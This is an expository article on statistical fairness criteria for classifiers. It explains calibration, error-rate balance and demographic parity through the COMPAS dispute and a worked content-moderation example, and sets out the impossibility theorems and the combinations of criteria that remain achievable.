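# Fairness criteria for AI classifiers: calibration, error-rate balance and discrimination through proxies

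## Scores, errors and the three main fairness criteria

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into two classes, such as posts that break a platform's rules and posts that do not, fraudulent benefit claims and honest ones, or requests that a language model should refuse and requests it should answer. Every classifier makes mistakes, which can fall more heavily on one group of people than on another. A fairness criterion is a statistical condition for comparing groups, usually groups that differ in a protected attribute such as race, sex, religion or nationality. The law forbids discrimination based on these attributes or views it with suspicion. Researchers have proposed many fairness criteria, most of them closely related to one of three. Demographic parity requires the classifier to act against the same share of every group. Error-rate balance requires it to make mistakes at the same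 rates in every group. Calibration within groups requires a given score to correspond to the same likelihood of, for example, fraud in every group.

### The dispute over COMPAS

The modern debate over these criteria gained prominence in 2016 with COMPAS, a commercial tool from the company Northpointe that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The software produces scores from 1 to 10 based on a questionnaire that most defendants answer when they arrive at the jail. In Broward County, Florida, officials used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. For *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested there in 2013 and 2014 and checked who faced new charges within two years. The tool had wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals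 at almost twice the rate of white defendants.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending, because Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 "low". Of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, 805 (44.9%) had such a score, compared with 349 of the 1,488 white defendants who did not reoffend (23.5%). The tool made the opposite error more often for white defendants, rating 47.7% of those who reoffended low risk, compared with 28.0% of Black defendants who reoffended.

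Northpointe rejected ProPublica's conclusion. In *Response to ProPublica*, which carries the company's later name, Equivant, it objected that ProPublica's statistics ignored the different rates at which Black and white defendants reoffend. Northpointe instead measured the share of people COMPAS marks as high risk who go on to reoffend. On ProPublica's counts, the shares are close, at 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) adds that Flores and colleagues separately checked each score and found that it went with about the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups. Later retellings tend to credit Northpointe with both tests, but the tests are different, and a tool can pass one and fail the other.

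Northpointe also objected that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* repeated the comparison with high scores only, and the gap widened, with Black defendants who did not reoffend three times as likely as white ones to have a high score. It cited a regression in which Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same age and sex, with the same criminal record and later reoffending. Like the error-rate comparison, the regression compares the scores of defendants with the same outcome, but it adds more controls. It therefore does not answer Northpointe's argument, which compares the outcomes of defendants with the same score.

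*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had made a mistake in building its two-year data set, which inflated the share of reoffenders from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake changes how often a high-risk label proves right but barely changes the error rates, so ProPublica's central finding still holds.

Both sides had calculated correctly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that they were measuring different things. Rounder numbers make the difference easier to see.

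### A worked example: 2,000 reported posts

Suppose a social media platform receives reports about 1,000 posts by members of group A and 1,000 posts by members of group B. Of these, 500 posts from group A and 200 from group B actually break the rules. A case is called positive if it has the property the classifier looks for, which here is breaking the rules. A group's base rate is the share of its cases that are positive, so the base rate is 50% for group A and 20% for group B.

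A model gives each post a score between 0 and 1, which the platform reads as the probability that the post breaks the rules. In group A, 500 posts score 0.8 and 500 score 0.2. In group B, 200 posts score 0.8 and 800 score 0.05. The scores are accurate in the sense that 80% of the posts at 0.8 break the rules, as do 20% of those at 0.2 and 5% of those at 0.05. The platform sets a threshold of 0.5 and flags every post that scores at or above it. A flag is whatever adverse decision the classifier triggers, in this case removal.

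A table that crosses the decision with the truth is a confusion matrix. Here are the two groups side by side:

| | A: breaks the rules | A: harmless | B: breaks the rules | B: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 100 | 160 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 400 | 40 | 760 |

A flagged post is a true positive if it breaks the rules and a false positive if it doesn't. An unflagged post is a false negative if it breaks the rules and a true negative if it doesn't.

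The COMPAS dispute is almost entirely about which total to divide by. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that the classifier flags, so its denominator is a column total. It is 20% in group A (100 of 500 harmless posts) and 5% in group B (40 of 800). The false negative rate is the share of truly positive cases that the classifier misses. Its denominator is also a column total, and it is 20% in both groups (100 of 500 and 40 of 200). Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, so its denominator is a row total. It is 80% in both groups (400 of 500 and 160 of 200). The 40 posts wrongly removed from group B are therefore 5% of its harmless posts and 20% of its removals.

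The COMPAS figures have the same structure if a medium or high score counts as a flag. The two right-hand columns below are calculated from ProPublica's counts.

| | Posts, group A | Posts, group B | COMPAS, Black defendants | COMPAS, white defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged | 50% | 20% | 59% | 35% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% | 45% | 23% |
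| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 28% | 48% |
| Positives among cases not flagged | 20% | 5% | 35% | 29% |

We know the truth about each post because the example stipulates it, but for COMPAS the "truth" is whether a person was arrested again within two years, which may not match whether they committed a new crime. The recorded outcome that people use to train and test a model is called its label, and any flaw in the label affects every criterion that refers to the outcome.

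Each of the three criteria can be stated compactly in terms of probability, with Y for the true outcome, S for the score and G for the group. Two quantities are independent (⊥) if knowing one tells you nothing about the other. They are conditionally independent given a third if this holds among cases with the same value of the third. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, use the now-standard names: independence for S ⊥ G, separation for S ⊥ G given Y, and sufficiency for Y ⊥ G given S. Other names are also used, such as statistical parity for demographic parity, and Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complained of the field's "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation".

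### Demographic parity

Demographic parity holds when the classifier flags the same share of every group, whatever the true outcomes. A stronger version, independence, requires the scores to have the same distribution in every group, so that the same share of each group scores above any given threshold.

The example fails the criterion of equal removal rates because the platform removes 50% of group A's reported posts and 20% of group B's. To equalize the rates, it could remove another 300 of group B's posts, but all of them would have scores of 0.05 and 285 would be harmless. Or it could leave up 300 of group A's posts with scores of 0.8, of which 240 break the rules.

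Demographic parity addresses complaints about unequal burdens, such as a platform removing half of one group's posts but only a fifth of another's. A group of job applicants could make the same complaint about rejection rates. The criterion also suits people who distrust the labels, because it doesn't use them. If moderators have for years marked one group's slang as abuse, a comparison based on their verdicts will count the resulting removals as correct, but those removals still count toward the rates that demographic parity compares.

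Ignoring the outcome is also the criterion's main weakness. A platform could pass by removing the rule-breaking posts in one group and an equal number picked at random in the other. Chouldechova thinks the criterion suits employment and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but finds it hard to justify for predictions of reoffending and leaves it out of her analysis. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, similarly say that parity is sometimes a central goal and sometimes required by law, but that in much risk assessment it is neither feasible nor desirable.

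#### The four-fifths rule

People often treat demographic parity and the four-fifths rule as the same thing. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, says it is standard practice to compute one fairness number on a test set and compare it with a fixed threshold such as four-fifths. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978) and three other federal bodies set out the rule in guidelines on hiring tests. If the selection rate for one race, sex or ethnic group is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, the agencies will generally regard that as evidence of adverse impact. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, give the example of an employer who selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants. The ratio is 74%, which is below the 80% threshold.

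Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, while the four-fifths rule allows a gap as long as the lower rate is at least 80% of the higher. The four-fifths rule also compares rates of a good outcome. For the reported posts, the good outcome is staying up, which happens to 50% of group A's posts and 80% of group B's. The ratio is 62.5%, so the platform fails. But when the bad outcome is rare, a ratio of good outcomes can hide a large difference. If a benefits office investigates 2% of one group's claims and 1% of another's, it leaves 98% and 99% alone. The ratio is about 99%, so the office passes the four-fifths rule even though it investigates one group at twice the rate of the other.

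The ratio can also be affected by chance. Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that both hire 30% of the men and 20% of the women who apply, so the women's hiring rate is 67% of the men's at each. One firm had 100 applicants of each sex and the other had 10. At the smaller firm, hiring one more woman and one fewer man would reverse the finding and make men the disadvantaged group. Under the guidelines, a larger gap may not count if the numbers are small, and a smaller one may count if it is both statistically and practically significant.

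The four-fifths rule was a rule of thumb for deciding which tests the agencies should investigate, not a definition of discrimination. An employer whose ratio fell below four-fifths could still justify a test by showing that it predicted job performance. Raghavan and Kim document that US courts have declined to treat a ratio under four-fifths as either necessary or sufficient for a finding of disparate impact, the legal term for a neutral-looking practice that screens out one group disproportionately. Developers who tune a model to reach 80% are therefore mistaken if they believe this makes it lawful.

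The rule of thumb is now in doubt. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded on 9 June 2026 that the 1978 guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the employment provisions of the Civil Rights Act. The law firm Crowell & Moring pointed out in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) that the opinion does not have the force of law and that employers can still face disparate-impact claims. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC projected in its agenda that it would issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding the interpretive parts of the guidelines, with effect from January 2027.

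### Error-rate balance

Error-rate balance, also known as equalised odds, holds when all groups have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. Separation extends this criterion to the whole score. It holds when, among cases with the same true outcome, scores have the same distribution in every group, so the error rates match at every threshold.

The reported posts meet only half of this test. The false negative rate is 20% in both groups, but the false positive rate is four times as high in group A as in group B.

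Unequal false positive rates would give members of group A who have broken no rule a reason to complain. One in five of their harmless posts is removed, against one in twenty for the other group, and nothing they did accounts for the difference. Kleinberg and colleagues argue more generally that people in different groups who behave alike should receive comparable treatment, and that the harmless members of the higher-scoring group have done nothing to warrant their higher scores. ProPublica made the same complaint about COMPAS. False negatives affect the people the classifier is supposed to protect. If a platform missed more of the abuse that came from one group, the targets of that group's abuse would have the grievance.

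Chouldechova calculates how a gap in false positive rates affects penalties when the risk label determines them. Under a policy that gives every high-risk defendant one fixed penalty and everyone else a lighter one, the average difference in penalty between Black and white defendants who would not have reoffended is the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference between the two groups' false positive rates. With ProPublica's rates and penalties twelve months apart, that is 12 × (0.449 − 0.235), or a little over two and a half months. Real judges do not follow such a rule, but the formula shows how error rates can affect the length of penalties.

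Equal opportunity is a weaker version of equalised odds. Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed both criteria, and equal opportunity keeps only one of the two equalities: the classifier must correctly identify the same share of truly positive cases in each group. Hardt and colleagues had in mind cases where the positives deserve a good outcome, such as borrowers who would repay a loan. In a system that flags wrongdoing, the negatives deserve the good outcome, so the criterion can be read in two ways. Read literally, it compares the share of rule-breaking posts that the platform catches, and the example passes because that share is 80% in both groups. If the criterion is instead meant to protect people who deserve a good outcome, as in the loan case, the relevant figure is the share of harmless posts that stay up. The example then fails, because that share is 80% in group A and 95% in group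 B. A claim that a moderation or fraud system "satisfies equal opportunity" is therefore of little use unless the reader knows which share was compared.

Kleinberg and colleagues use another variant, which compares average scores without a threshold. Balance for the positive class means that truly positive cases have the same average score in each group, and balance for the negative class is the same condition for truly negative cases. In the example, rule-breaking posts average 0.68 in group A and 0.65 in group B, so balance for the positive class narrowly fails even though the false negative rates are identical. Balance for the negative class fails by more, since harmless posts average 0.32 in group A and about 0.09 in group B.

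Two groups' harmless posts can also have the same average score but different error rates. Suppose every harmless post in one group scored 0.3, while in another group half scored 0 and half scored 0.6. Both averages would be 0.3, but at a threshold of 0.5 the platform would flag none of the harmless posts in the first group and half of those in the second. Equal average scores therefore follow from separation but are not enough to establish it.

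Error-rate balance also depends on the threshold. The two groups have equal false negative rates at a threshold of 0.5. If the platform lowered the threshold to 0.1, it would flag every post in group A but still only the 200 high-scoring posts in group B, so it would miss none of group A's rule-breaking posts and 20% of group B's. An audit that reports balanced errors has shown balance only at the threshold it used. For COMPAS, however, Chouldechova found unequal error rates across the range of cut-offs, so the choice of threshold did not change the verdict.

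### Calibration within groups

Calibration within groups holds when, in every group, a share s of the cases with score s is truly positive. The example is constructed to meet this criterion. Among posts scored 0.8, 400 of 500 in group A and 160 of 200 in group B break the rules. Each lower score occurs in only one group and is accurate there, since 100 of the 500 posts scored 0.2 and 40 of the 800 scored 0.05 break the rules.

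Kleinberg and colleagues describe calibration as requiring that scores mean what they are supposed to mean. If a moderator or judge knew that they did not, they would have a reason to consider a person's group as well as the score, and to treat two people with the same score differently. Those who have to act on miscalibrated scores can therefore object to them, and so can anyone whose group's risk the scores overstate. In ProPublica's COMPAS data, 47.5% of women with a high-risk rating reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with the same rating. A woman with that rating could fairly object that it overstated her risk. The differences by race are smaller, and run in the opposite direction from what a reader of *Machine Bias* might expect. In every risk band, Black defendants reoffended somewhat more often than white defendants, so the label, if anything, slightly understated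 their recorded risk.

Sufficiency is a little weaker than calibration. It requires that people with the same score have the same chance of being positive in both groups, but that chance need not equal the score. If the platform relabelled every 0.8 as 0.6 in both groups, sufficiency would still hold, but the scores would no longer be calibrated. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10 and are not probabilities, so when Chouldechova calls them approximately "well-calibrated" she means what Matsui Smola and Smola call sufficiency. A simple way to get from sufficiency to calibration is to replace each score with the reoffending rate of everyone who received it, both races pooled, as *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) does for COMPAS.

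Equal precision, or predictive parity, is the related criterion most often mistaken for calibration. It concerns all flagged cases together, whereas calibration concerns each score separately, and neither guarantees the other. In the earlier example, where the platform lowers its threshold to 0.1, precision in group A drops to 50% because the platform now removes all 1,000 posts and half are harmless. Precision in group B stays at 80%. The scores have not changed and are as well calibrated as before. Chouldechova explains that precision differs because the two groups' scores are distributed differently above the threshold.

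A model can also have equal precision in both groups without being calibrated. If the model gave 0.95 to the group A posts that now get 0.8, and left group B's scores unchanged, the platform would still flag the same posts at a threshold of 0.5. Precision would be 80% in both groups, but the scores would overstate the risk of every flagged post in group A.

Checking only the flagged cases is a related mistake, because sufficiency can also fail among the unflagged ones. In the original example, 20% of unflagged posts in group A break the rules, compared with 5% in group B. The scores reflect this difference, since unflagged posts score 0.2 in group A and 0.05 in group B, but the decision is "not flagged" for both. Applying a threshold to a score discards information, so the yes-or-no decision can violate sufficiency even when the score satisfies it.

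### Older versions of the argument

These comparisons all originated outside machine learning. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 left American employers unsure whether their tests for job applicants were legal, because many of the tests had a disparate racial impact, even if no one intended it. The agencies eventually responded with the comparison of selection rates in the 1978 guidelines. Calibration became part of the accepted professional standard in educational and psychological testing, where testers describe a calibrated instrument as free from predictive bias. ProPublica's reporters took their comparison of error rates from a 2006 study by Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army. He followed 532 men in a work-release programme and found that another risk instrument had wrongly classed 42.7% of the African Americans as high risk, compared with 27.7% of the white men.

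Psychologists and statisticians had already had this theoretical dispute. Matsui Smola and Smola trace it to papers on educational and employment tests by Darlington and Thorndike in 1971, Cole in 1973, and Petersen and Novick in 1976. The researchers proposed several definitions of a fair test, each of which seemed reasonable, and found that they could not all hold at once.

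## Which criteria can hold together

The conflict that test researchers encountered in the 1970s follows from arithmetic. A group's base rate and a classifier's precision and two error rates all come from the same confusion matrix, so once the base rate is given, nobody can choose the other three independently. School algebra is enough to prove which criteria conflict when base rates differ and which combinations remain possible.

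### Equal precision and equal error rates

Take one group of N cases with base rate p. It has pN positive cases and (1 − p)N negative ones. Write FNR for the false negative rate and FPR for the false positive rate. The classifier catches every positive case except the share it misses, so the number of true positives is

TP = pN × (1 − FNR).

It wrongly flags a share FPR of the negative cases, so the number of false positives is

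FP = (1 − p)N × FPR.

Precision also goes by the name positive predictive value, or PPV. If 80% of flags are right, there is one wrong flag for every four right ones, and in general

FP / TP = (1 − PPV) / PPV.

Put the first two lines into the third, cancel N and solve for FPR. The result is the identity that Chouldechova used to explain the COMPAS figures:

**FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)**

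For the reported posts in group A, half of which break the rules, the false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. For those in group B, a fifth of which do, it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. Precision and the false negative rate are the same in both groups, so the fourfold gap comes entirely from p/(1 − p), the odds that a reported post in the group breaks the rules.

Suppose the platform wants to lower group A's false positive rate to 5% and keep precision at 80%. Then 0.05 = 1 × 0.25 × (1 − FNR), so 1 − FNR is 0.2 and the false negative rate must rise from 20% to 80%. The platform would remove 125 of group A's posts instead of 500. Of those 125, 100 would break the rules and 25 would be harmless. Another 400 rule-breaking posts would stay up.

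The platform can't instead raise group B's false positive rate to 20% while keeping precision at 80%. It would have to wrongly remove 160 harmless posts and correctly remove four times as many, or 640, but group B has only 200 posts that break the rules.

The platform could instead give up equal precision. If both error rates were 20% in both groups, it would remove 160 rule-breaking and 160 harmless posts from group B, so precision there would drop to 50%.

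In general, if two groups have the same precision and the same two error rates, the identity forces p/(1 − p), and hence the base rate, to be the same too. The exception, which short statements of the result tend to leave out, is a classifier that never flags a negative case. Its precision is 100%, so both sides of the identity are zero and the identity no longer constrains the base rates. For example, a platform that removed 80% of the rule-breaking posts in each group and no harmless ones would have equal precision and equal error rates across the groups. Among the posts it left up, however, 17% would break the rules in group A and 5% in group B.

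COMPAS made many false positives, and the two groups' recorded base rates were 51% and 39%, so at any cut-off with equal precision, at least one of its error rates had to differ between the groups.

### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's identity applies to yes-or-no decisions, and Kleinberg and colleagues proved the corresponding result for scores. Their three conditions are calibration within groups, balance for the negative class and balance for the positive class. Balance means that members of a class have the same average score in each group. A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect.

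The proof has two steps. If n cases in one group share a score s, calibration means that sn of them are positive. Their scores also add up to sn, so at each score the sum of the scores equals the number of positives. Adding over all scores, the same is true of the whole group. Dividing by the size of the group shows that **a calibrated score's average within a group equals that group's base rate**, a fact that most of this section relies on. Group A's posts therefore have an average score of 0.5, and group B's have an average of 0.2.

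Next, split that average between the two kinds of case. Let x be the average score of the negative cases and y that of the positive cases. Then

(1 − p)x + py = p,

which rearranges to

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

The odds are again the first factor. In the example, x is 1 × (1 − 0.68) = 0.32 in group A and 0.25 × (1 − 0.65) = 0.0875 in group B.

The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If the odds differ, the equation can hold for both groups only when 1 − y is zero, so y is 1 and x is 0. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, every positive case must score exactly 1 and every negative case exactly 0, which is perfect prediction. If the odds are the same, both groups have the same equation and the conflict disappears.

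The theorem holds however the scores are produced. It applies to a judge's estimates as well as a program's, to scores that use group membership and scores that don't, and to methods that assign some scores at random. A yes-or-no classifier is a special case with only two scores. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect.

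Nor does it help much to weaken calibration. The proof used it only to fix each group's average score, and even that is more than it needs. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, examined a weaker condition that some philosophers prefer. Base rate tracking allows average scores to be off, provided they are off by the same amount d in each group. The equation becomes (1 − p)x + py = p + d. Subtracting group B's version from group A's removes d and leaves

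(p_A − p_B)(y − x) = p_A − p_B.

So if the base rates differ, y − x must be 1, and prediction is perfect again.

#### How useful are the two exceptions?

Perfect prediction requires that cases with identical inputs always have the same outcome. This may be true for some technical rules, such as a ban on a particular file, but it is unrealistic to expect it for reoffending or fraud.

Equal base rates make the three conditions compatible but don't guarantee that a score meets them. Giving every post the base rate as its score would satisfy all three but be useless for deciding which posts to remove. A more informative score may still fail. Suppose half the posts in each group break the rules, but the model is more accurate on one group's slang and gives that group's posts scores of 0.8 or 0.2, while the other group's posts get 0.6 or 0.4. Both sets of scores are calibrated, but they fail the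 balance condition for rule-breaking posts, whose average score is 0.68 in the first group and 0.52 in the second.

Most of this literature treats base rates as fixed. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, let them change, because people who know they will be classified may behave differently. In their construction, an institution first adds randomness to its classifier until both groups face the same error rates. It then adjusts each group's penalty for being flagged, such as the size of a fine, until both groups comply with the rule equally often. The two confusion matrices are then identical, so precision is equal too. However, two people who receive the same decision may face different penalties because of their group. Penn and Patty find that penalties can also be kept equal in many settings, but not in all. A platform that suspended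 members of one group for longer than members of another for the same offence would need to justify the difference, even if its error rates were equal.

### Demographic parity and the other two criteria

Independence, the strong form of demographic parity, requires both groups to have the same distribution of scores, and therefore the same average score. But a calibrated score averages to each group's base rate, 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B, so no calibrated score can satisfy independence when base rates differ. Even a perfect score would violate independence, since it would be 1 for half of group A's posts and a fifth of group B's. Matsui Smola and Smola show that the conflict also holds for sufficiency, a looser version of calibration in which scores need not be probabilities. The same argument applies after replacing each score with the share of cases at that score that are positive.

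The proof is about scores, but many audits look only at flags. Calibrated scores can produce equal flag rates at a single threshold. Suppose the platform takes 300 of group A's 500 high-scoring posts at random and gives them the same score as the group's 500 low-scoring posts. Of these 800 posts, 340 break the rules, so a shared score of 0.425 keeps the scores calibrated. At a threshold of 0.5, the platform now removes 200 posts from each group, with 80% precision in both. It also misses 68% of the rule-breaking posts in group A, up from 20%, because it has deliberately discarded information about them.

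Demographic parity and error-rate balance conflict for a different reason. A group's flag rate is made up of the positive cases that the classifier catches and the negative cases that it wrongly flags:

flag rate = p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR.

If both error rates are the same in the two groups, subtracting one group's flag rate from the other's gives

gap in flag rates = (1 − FNR − FPR) × gap in base rates.

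McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, derived this formula and concluded from it that equal error rates shrink the difference between the groups without removing it. This holds for any classifier that is better than chance but not perfect, because the bracket then lies between 0 and 1. With both error rates at 20%, the 30-point gap between the base rates of groups A and B becomes an 18-point gap in removals.

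If two groups have equal error rates, the classifier flags them at the same rate only if their base rates are equal or it flags positive and negative cases equally often. In the second case, its decisions carry no information about the outcome. Matsui Smola and Smola prove a similar result for scores. When base rates differ, a score that satisfies both independence and separation is unrelated to the outcome.

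Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) give an example of such a classifier in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*. A bank preselects mortgage applicants who seem likely to repay. Of 6,000 experienced workers, 2,000 did repay, and of 2,000 young workers, 200 did. The bank selects 30% of each group. In both groups, it also selects 30% of those who repaid and 30% of those who didn't, so it satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds, but it predicts repayment no better than a lottery. Bargh and colleagues worry that many legal and professional frameworks rely on demographic parity because it needs no labels. They recommend comparing the groups' base rates before enforcing it, which is sensible but hard to do where parity is most attractive, because without reliable labels the base rates are unknown too.

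### What remains possible when base rates differ

An informative model can satisfy any one of the criteria on its own. The scores in the example are already calibrated. The platform can equalise removal rates by choosing a threshold for each group and, if necessary, selecting at random among posts with tied scores. Hardt and colleagues showed how to balance error rates using an existing score by randomising some decisions. For the reported posts, the platform would keep its decisions for group A unchanged and remove 192 of group B's 200 high-scoring posts and 128 of its 800 low-scoring ones, picking both sets at random. On average, that removes 160 rule-breaking and 160 harmless posts, so both error rates are 20%, as in group A. This is 120 more harmless posts than the platform removed before, with no increase in the number of rule-breaking posts removed.

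For yes-or-no decisions, Defrance and De Bie (2025), in *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, worked out which of seven criteria can be combined. Each criterion requires one statistic to be equal across two groups: the flag rate, the two error rates, precision, the share of positives among unflagged cases, overall accuracy, and the ratio of false negatives to false positives. Twelve combinations are maximal, meaning that adding any other of the seven criteria makes them impossible. Seven are pairs and five are triples, so no four criteria can hold together. A combination counts as possible if it leaves the entries of the confusion matrices some freedom over a range of base rates. It doesn't have to allow a good classifier, so the results are more useful for ruling out combinations than for recommending them.

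#### Calibration with one error rate

In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) asked how much error-rate balance a calibrated classifier can achieve. They measured errors with average scores. The generalised false positive rate is the average score of the negative cases (x in the proof above), and the generalised false negative rate is 1 − y.

On a graph with one of these rates on each axis, the equation x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y) is a straight line through the origin. Every calibrated score for a group lies on that group's line. The origin is perfect prediction, and the far end is the score that gives everyone the base rate. The impossibility theorem follows because two groups with different base rates have different lines, which meet only at the origin. The groups can still have the same x or the same 1 − y. Pleiss and colleagues prove that, unless prediction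 is perfect, calibration allows at most one such equality, or equality on one weighted sum of the two errors.

Their method makes the better-predicted group worse. It picks a random share of that group and replaces their scores with the group's base rate, which preserves calibration and moves the group out along its line. If the two groups' errors are e₁ and e₂, with e₁ the larger, and the base-rate score for the second group has error t₂, the share to replace is

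α = (e₁ − e₂) / (t₂ − e₂).

In the example, the generalised false negative rate is 0.32 in group A and 0.35 in group B. Giving every post in group A a score of 0.5 would raise that group's rate to 0.5. So α is 0.03/0.18, and the platform would equalise the two rates by replacing the scores of one in six of group A's posts with 0.5. This would also raise the average score of group A's harmless posts from 0.32 to 0.35, against 0.0875 in group B, which would widen the gap in generalised false positive rates. Pleiss and colleagues show that equalising one error rate in this way always widens the gap in the other.

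Equalising the generalised false positive rate instead is impossible here. Group B's harmless posts would have to average 0.32, but a calibrated score can average at most 0.2 on them, by giving them all 0.2. Pleiss and colleagues likewise could not match the generalised false positive rates of Black and white defendants in COMPAS with calibrated scores, because the score for white defendants would have had to be worse than an uninformative one. On a data set for predicting income, they could equalise false negatives between men and women, but the gap in false positives grew. The adjustment did little harm only on a small heart disease data set, where the two age groups had started with almost equal weighted errors.

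This method is hard to like because it doesn't help anyone in the worse-off group and it chooses by lottery whose information to ignore. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge these problems, and prove that as long as calibration is required, no other method can reach the same equality with fewer errors. They advise choosing one of the two goals or collecting better data on the group that the model predicts badly. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) proposes avoiding the lottery by varying how much information the decision-maker collects about people in each group until one of the error rates matches across groups.

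Calibrated scores may also give both groups the same rate for one type of error by chance, as they do for the reported posts, where the platform misses 20% of rule-breaking posts in each group. How likely this is depends on how the scores are distributed. *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* gives distributional assumptions under which calibrated scores cannot equalize even one of the two error rates.

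#### Calibrated scores with balanced decisions

Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, found a more attractive combination, which requires calibration of the score but error-rate balance only of the decisions based on it, with one threshold for everyone.

This is possible exactly when, in each group, precision is at least as high as the threshold and the share of positives among unflagged cases is below it. Every flagged case has a score at or above the threshold, so the average score of flagged cases is also at or above it. If the scores are calibrated, that average equals precision. The same reasoning applies to unflagged cases, whose scores are all below the threshold. Conversely, if a set of decisions meets both conditions, one can give all flagged cases in a group that group's precision as their score, and all unflagged cases the share of positives among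 them. Those scores are calibrated and lead to exactly those decisions.

The balanced decisions described earlier for the reported posts happen to qualify. Group A keeps its scores of 0.8 and 0.2. In group B, the 320 posts picked for removal get a score of 0.5, because half of them break the rules, and the other 680 get about 0.06, because 40 of them do. These scores are calibrated within both groups, and at a threshold of 0.5, both error rates are 20% in each group.

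This is consistent with the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, which rules out a single score that is both calibrated and balanced. The new score isn't balanced, since harmless posts average 0.32 in group A and about 0.15 in group B. Chouldechova's identity rules out decisions with both equal error rates and equal precision, and here precision is 80% in group A and 50% in group B. Reich and Vijaykumar contradict neither result because they apply calibration to the score and equal error rates to the decision. Thresholds make this possible because they discard information. Posts that score 0.5 and 0.8 are both removed, and the error rates don't reflect the difference in their scores.

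The combination has drawbacks. Precision is unequal, so a removal is much weaker evidence of wrongdoing in group B than in group A. The platform needs to know each person's group to compute the score, even though it applies the same threshold to everyone. The method also uses some randomisation. The scores are less accurate than they could be, because the platform has mixed together group B posts that it could tell apart.

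The combination is also not always available. In the example, group B's precision cannot exceed 50% if error rates are equal, so at any threshold over 0.5 the only solution is to remove nothing. Reich and Vijaykumar show that more informative data widens the range of thresholds that work.

For COMPAS, at a cut-off of 0.54, Reich and Vijaykumar removed the racial gap in error rates and kept the scores calibrated. Pleiss and colleagues had found no solution there because they tried to equalise average scores, while Reich and Vijaykumar only had to equalise decisions. Their second test used a US household survey to predict who would keep up with rent, mortgage and utility payments, and imagined a lender who approves only people with a score above about 0.9. With the most accurate scores, the lender would approve 79.5% of creditworthy applicants with more education and 66.1% of those with less.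 The adjusted scores made both figures 72.7%, at a small loss to the lender, and requiring calibration did not add to that loss. Removing sensitive features from the data, a common alternative, caused the lender a larger loss and reduced approval rates for creditworthy applicants to 60.3% for those with more education and 51.8% for those with less.

### Outcomes with more than two values

All the proofs so far assume that a case is either positive or negative. Some systems instead predict a quantity, such as the amount of an overpaid benefit, and not all the conflicts apply to them.

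Independence requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. If predictions are calibrated, their average in each group equals that group's average outcome, so calibration conflicts with independence when the groups' average outcomes differ.

Calibration and balance can hold together when outcomes are not binary, even if the groups' average outcomes differ and the predictions are imperfect. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) gives an example with outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model's only input is whether a person's outcome is in the upper or lower half, so it predicts 0.75 or 0.25. One group makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower half, and within each half group membership is unrelated to the outcome. The groups' average outcomes are therefore 0.7 and 0.3. Among people with a prediction of 0.75, both groups'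 outcomes average 0.75, and the same holds for 0.25, so the predictions are calibrated. They are also balanced, because two people with the same outcome get the same prediction, but they are far from perfect because they don't distinguish between outcomes within a half. This construction doesn't work with a yes-or-no outcome, because a prediction that depends only on the outcome either separates the two classes completely or is the same for everyone.

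Elzayn and Goldin give two conditions that rule out tidy examples like this one. The conflict returns if a group's share of the population only rises, or only falls, as the outcome increases, and the average prediction never changes faster than the outcome. Their example breaks the second condition because the prediction jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 as the outcome passes one half. Models that pull their predictions towards the average, as many do, are more likely to meet this condition.

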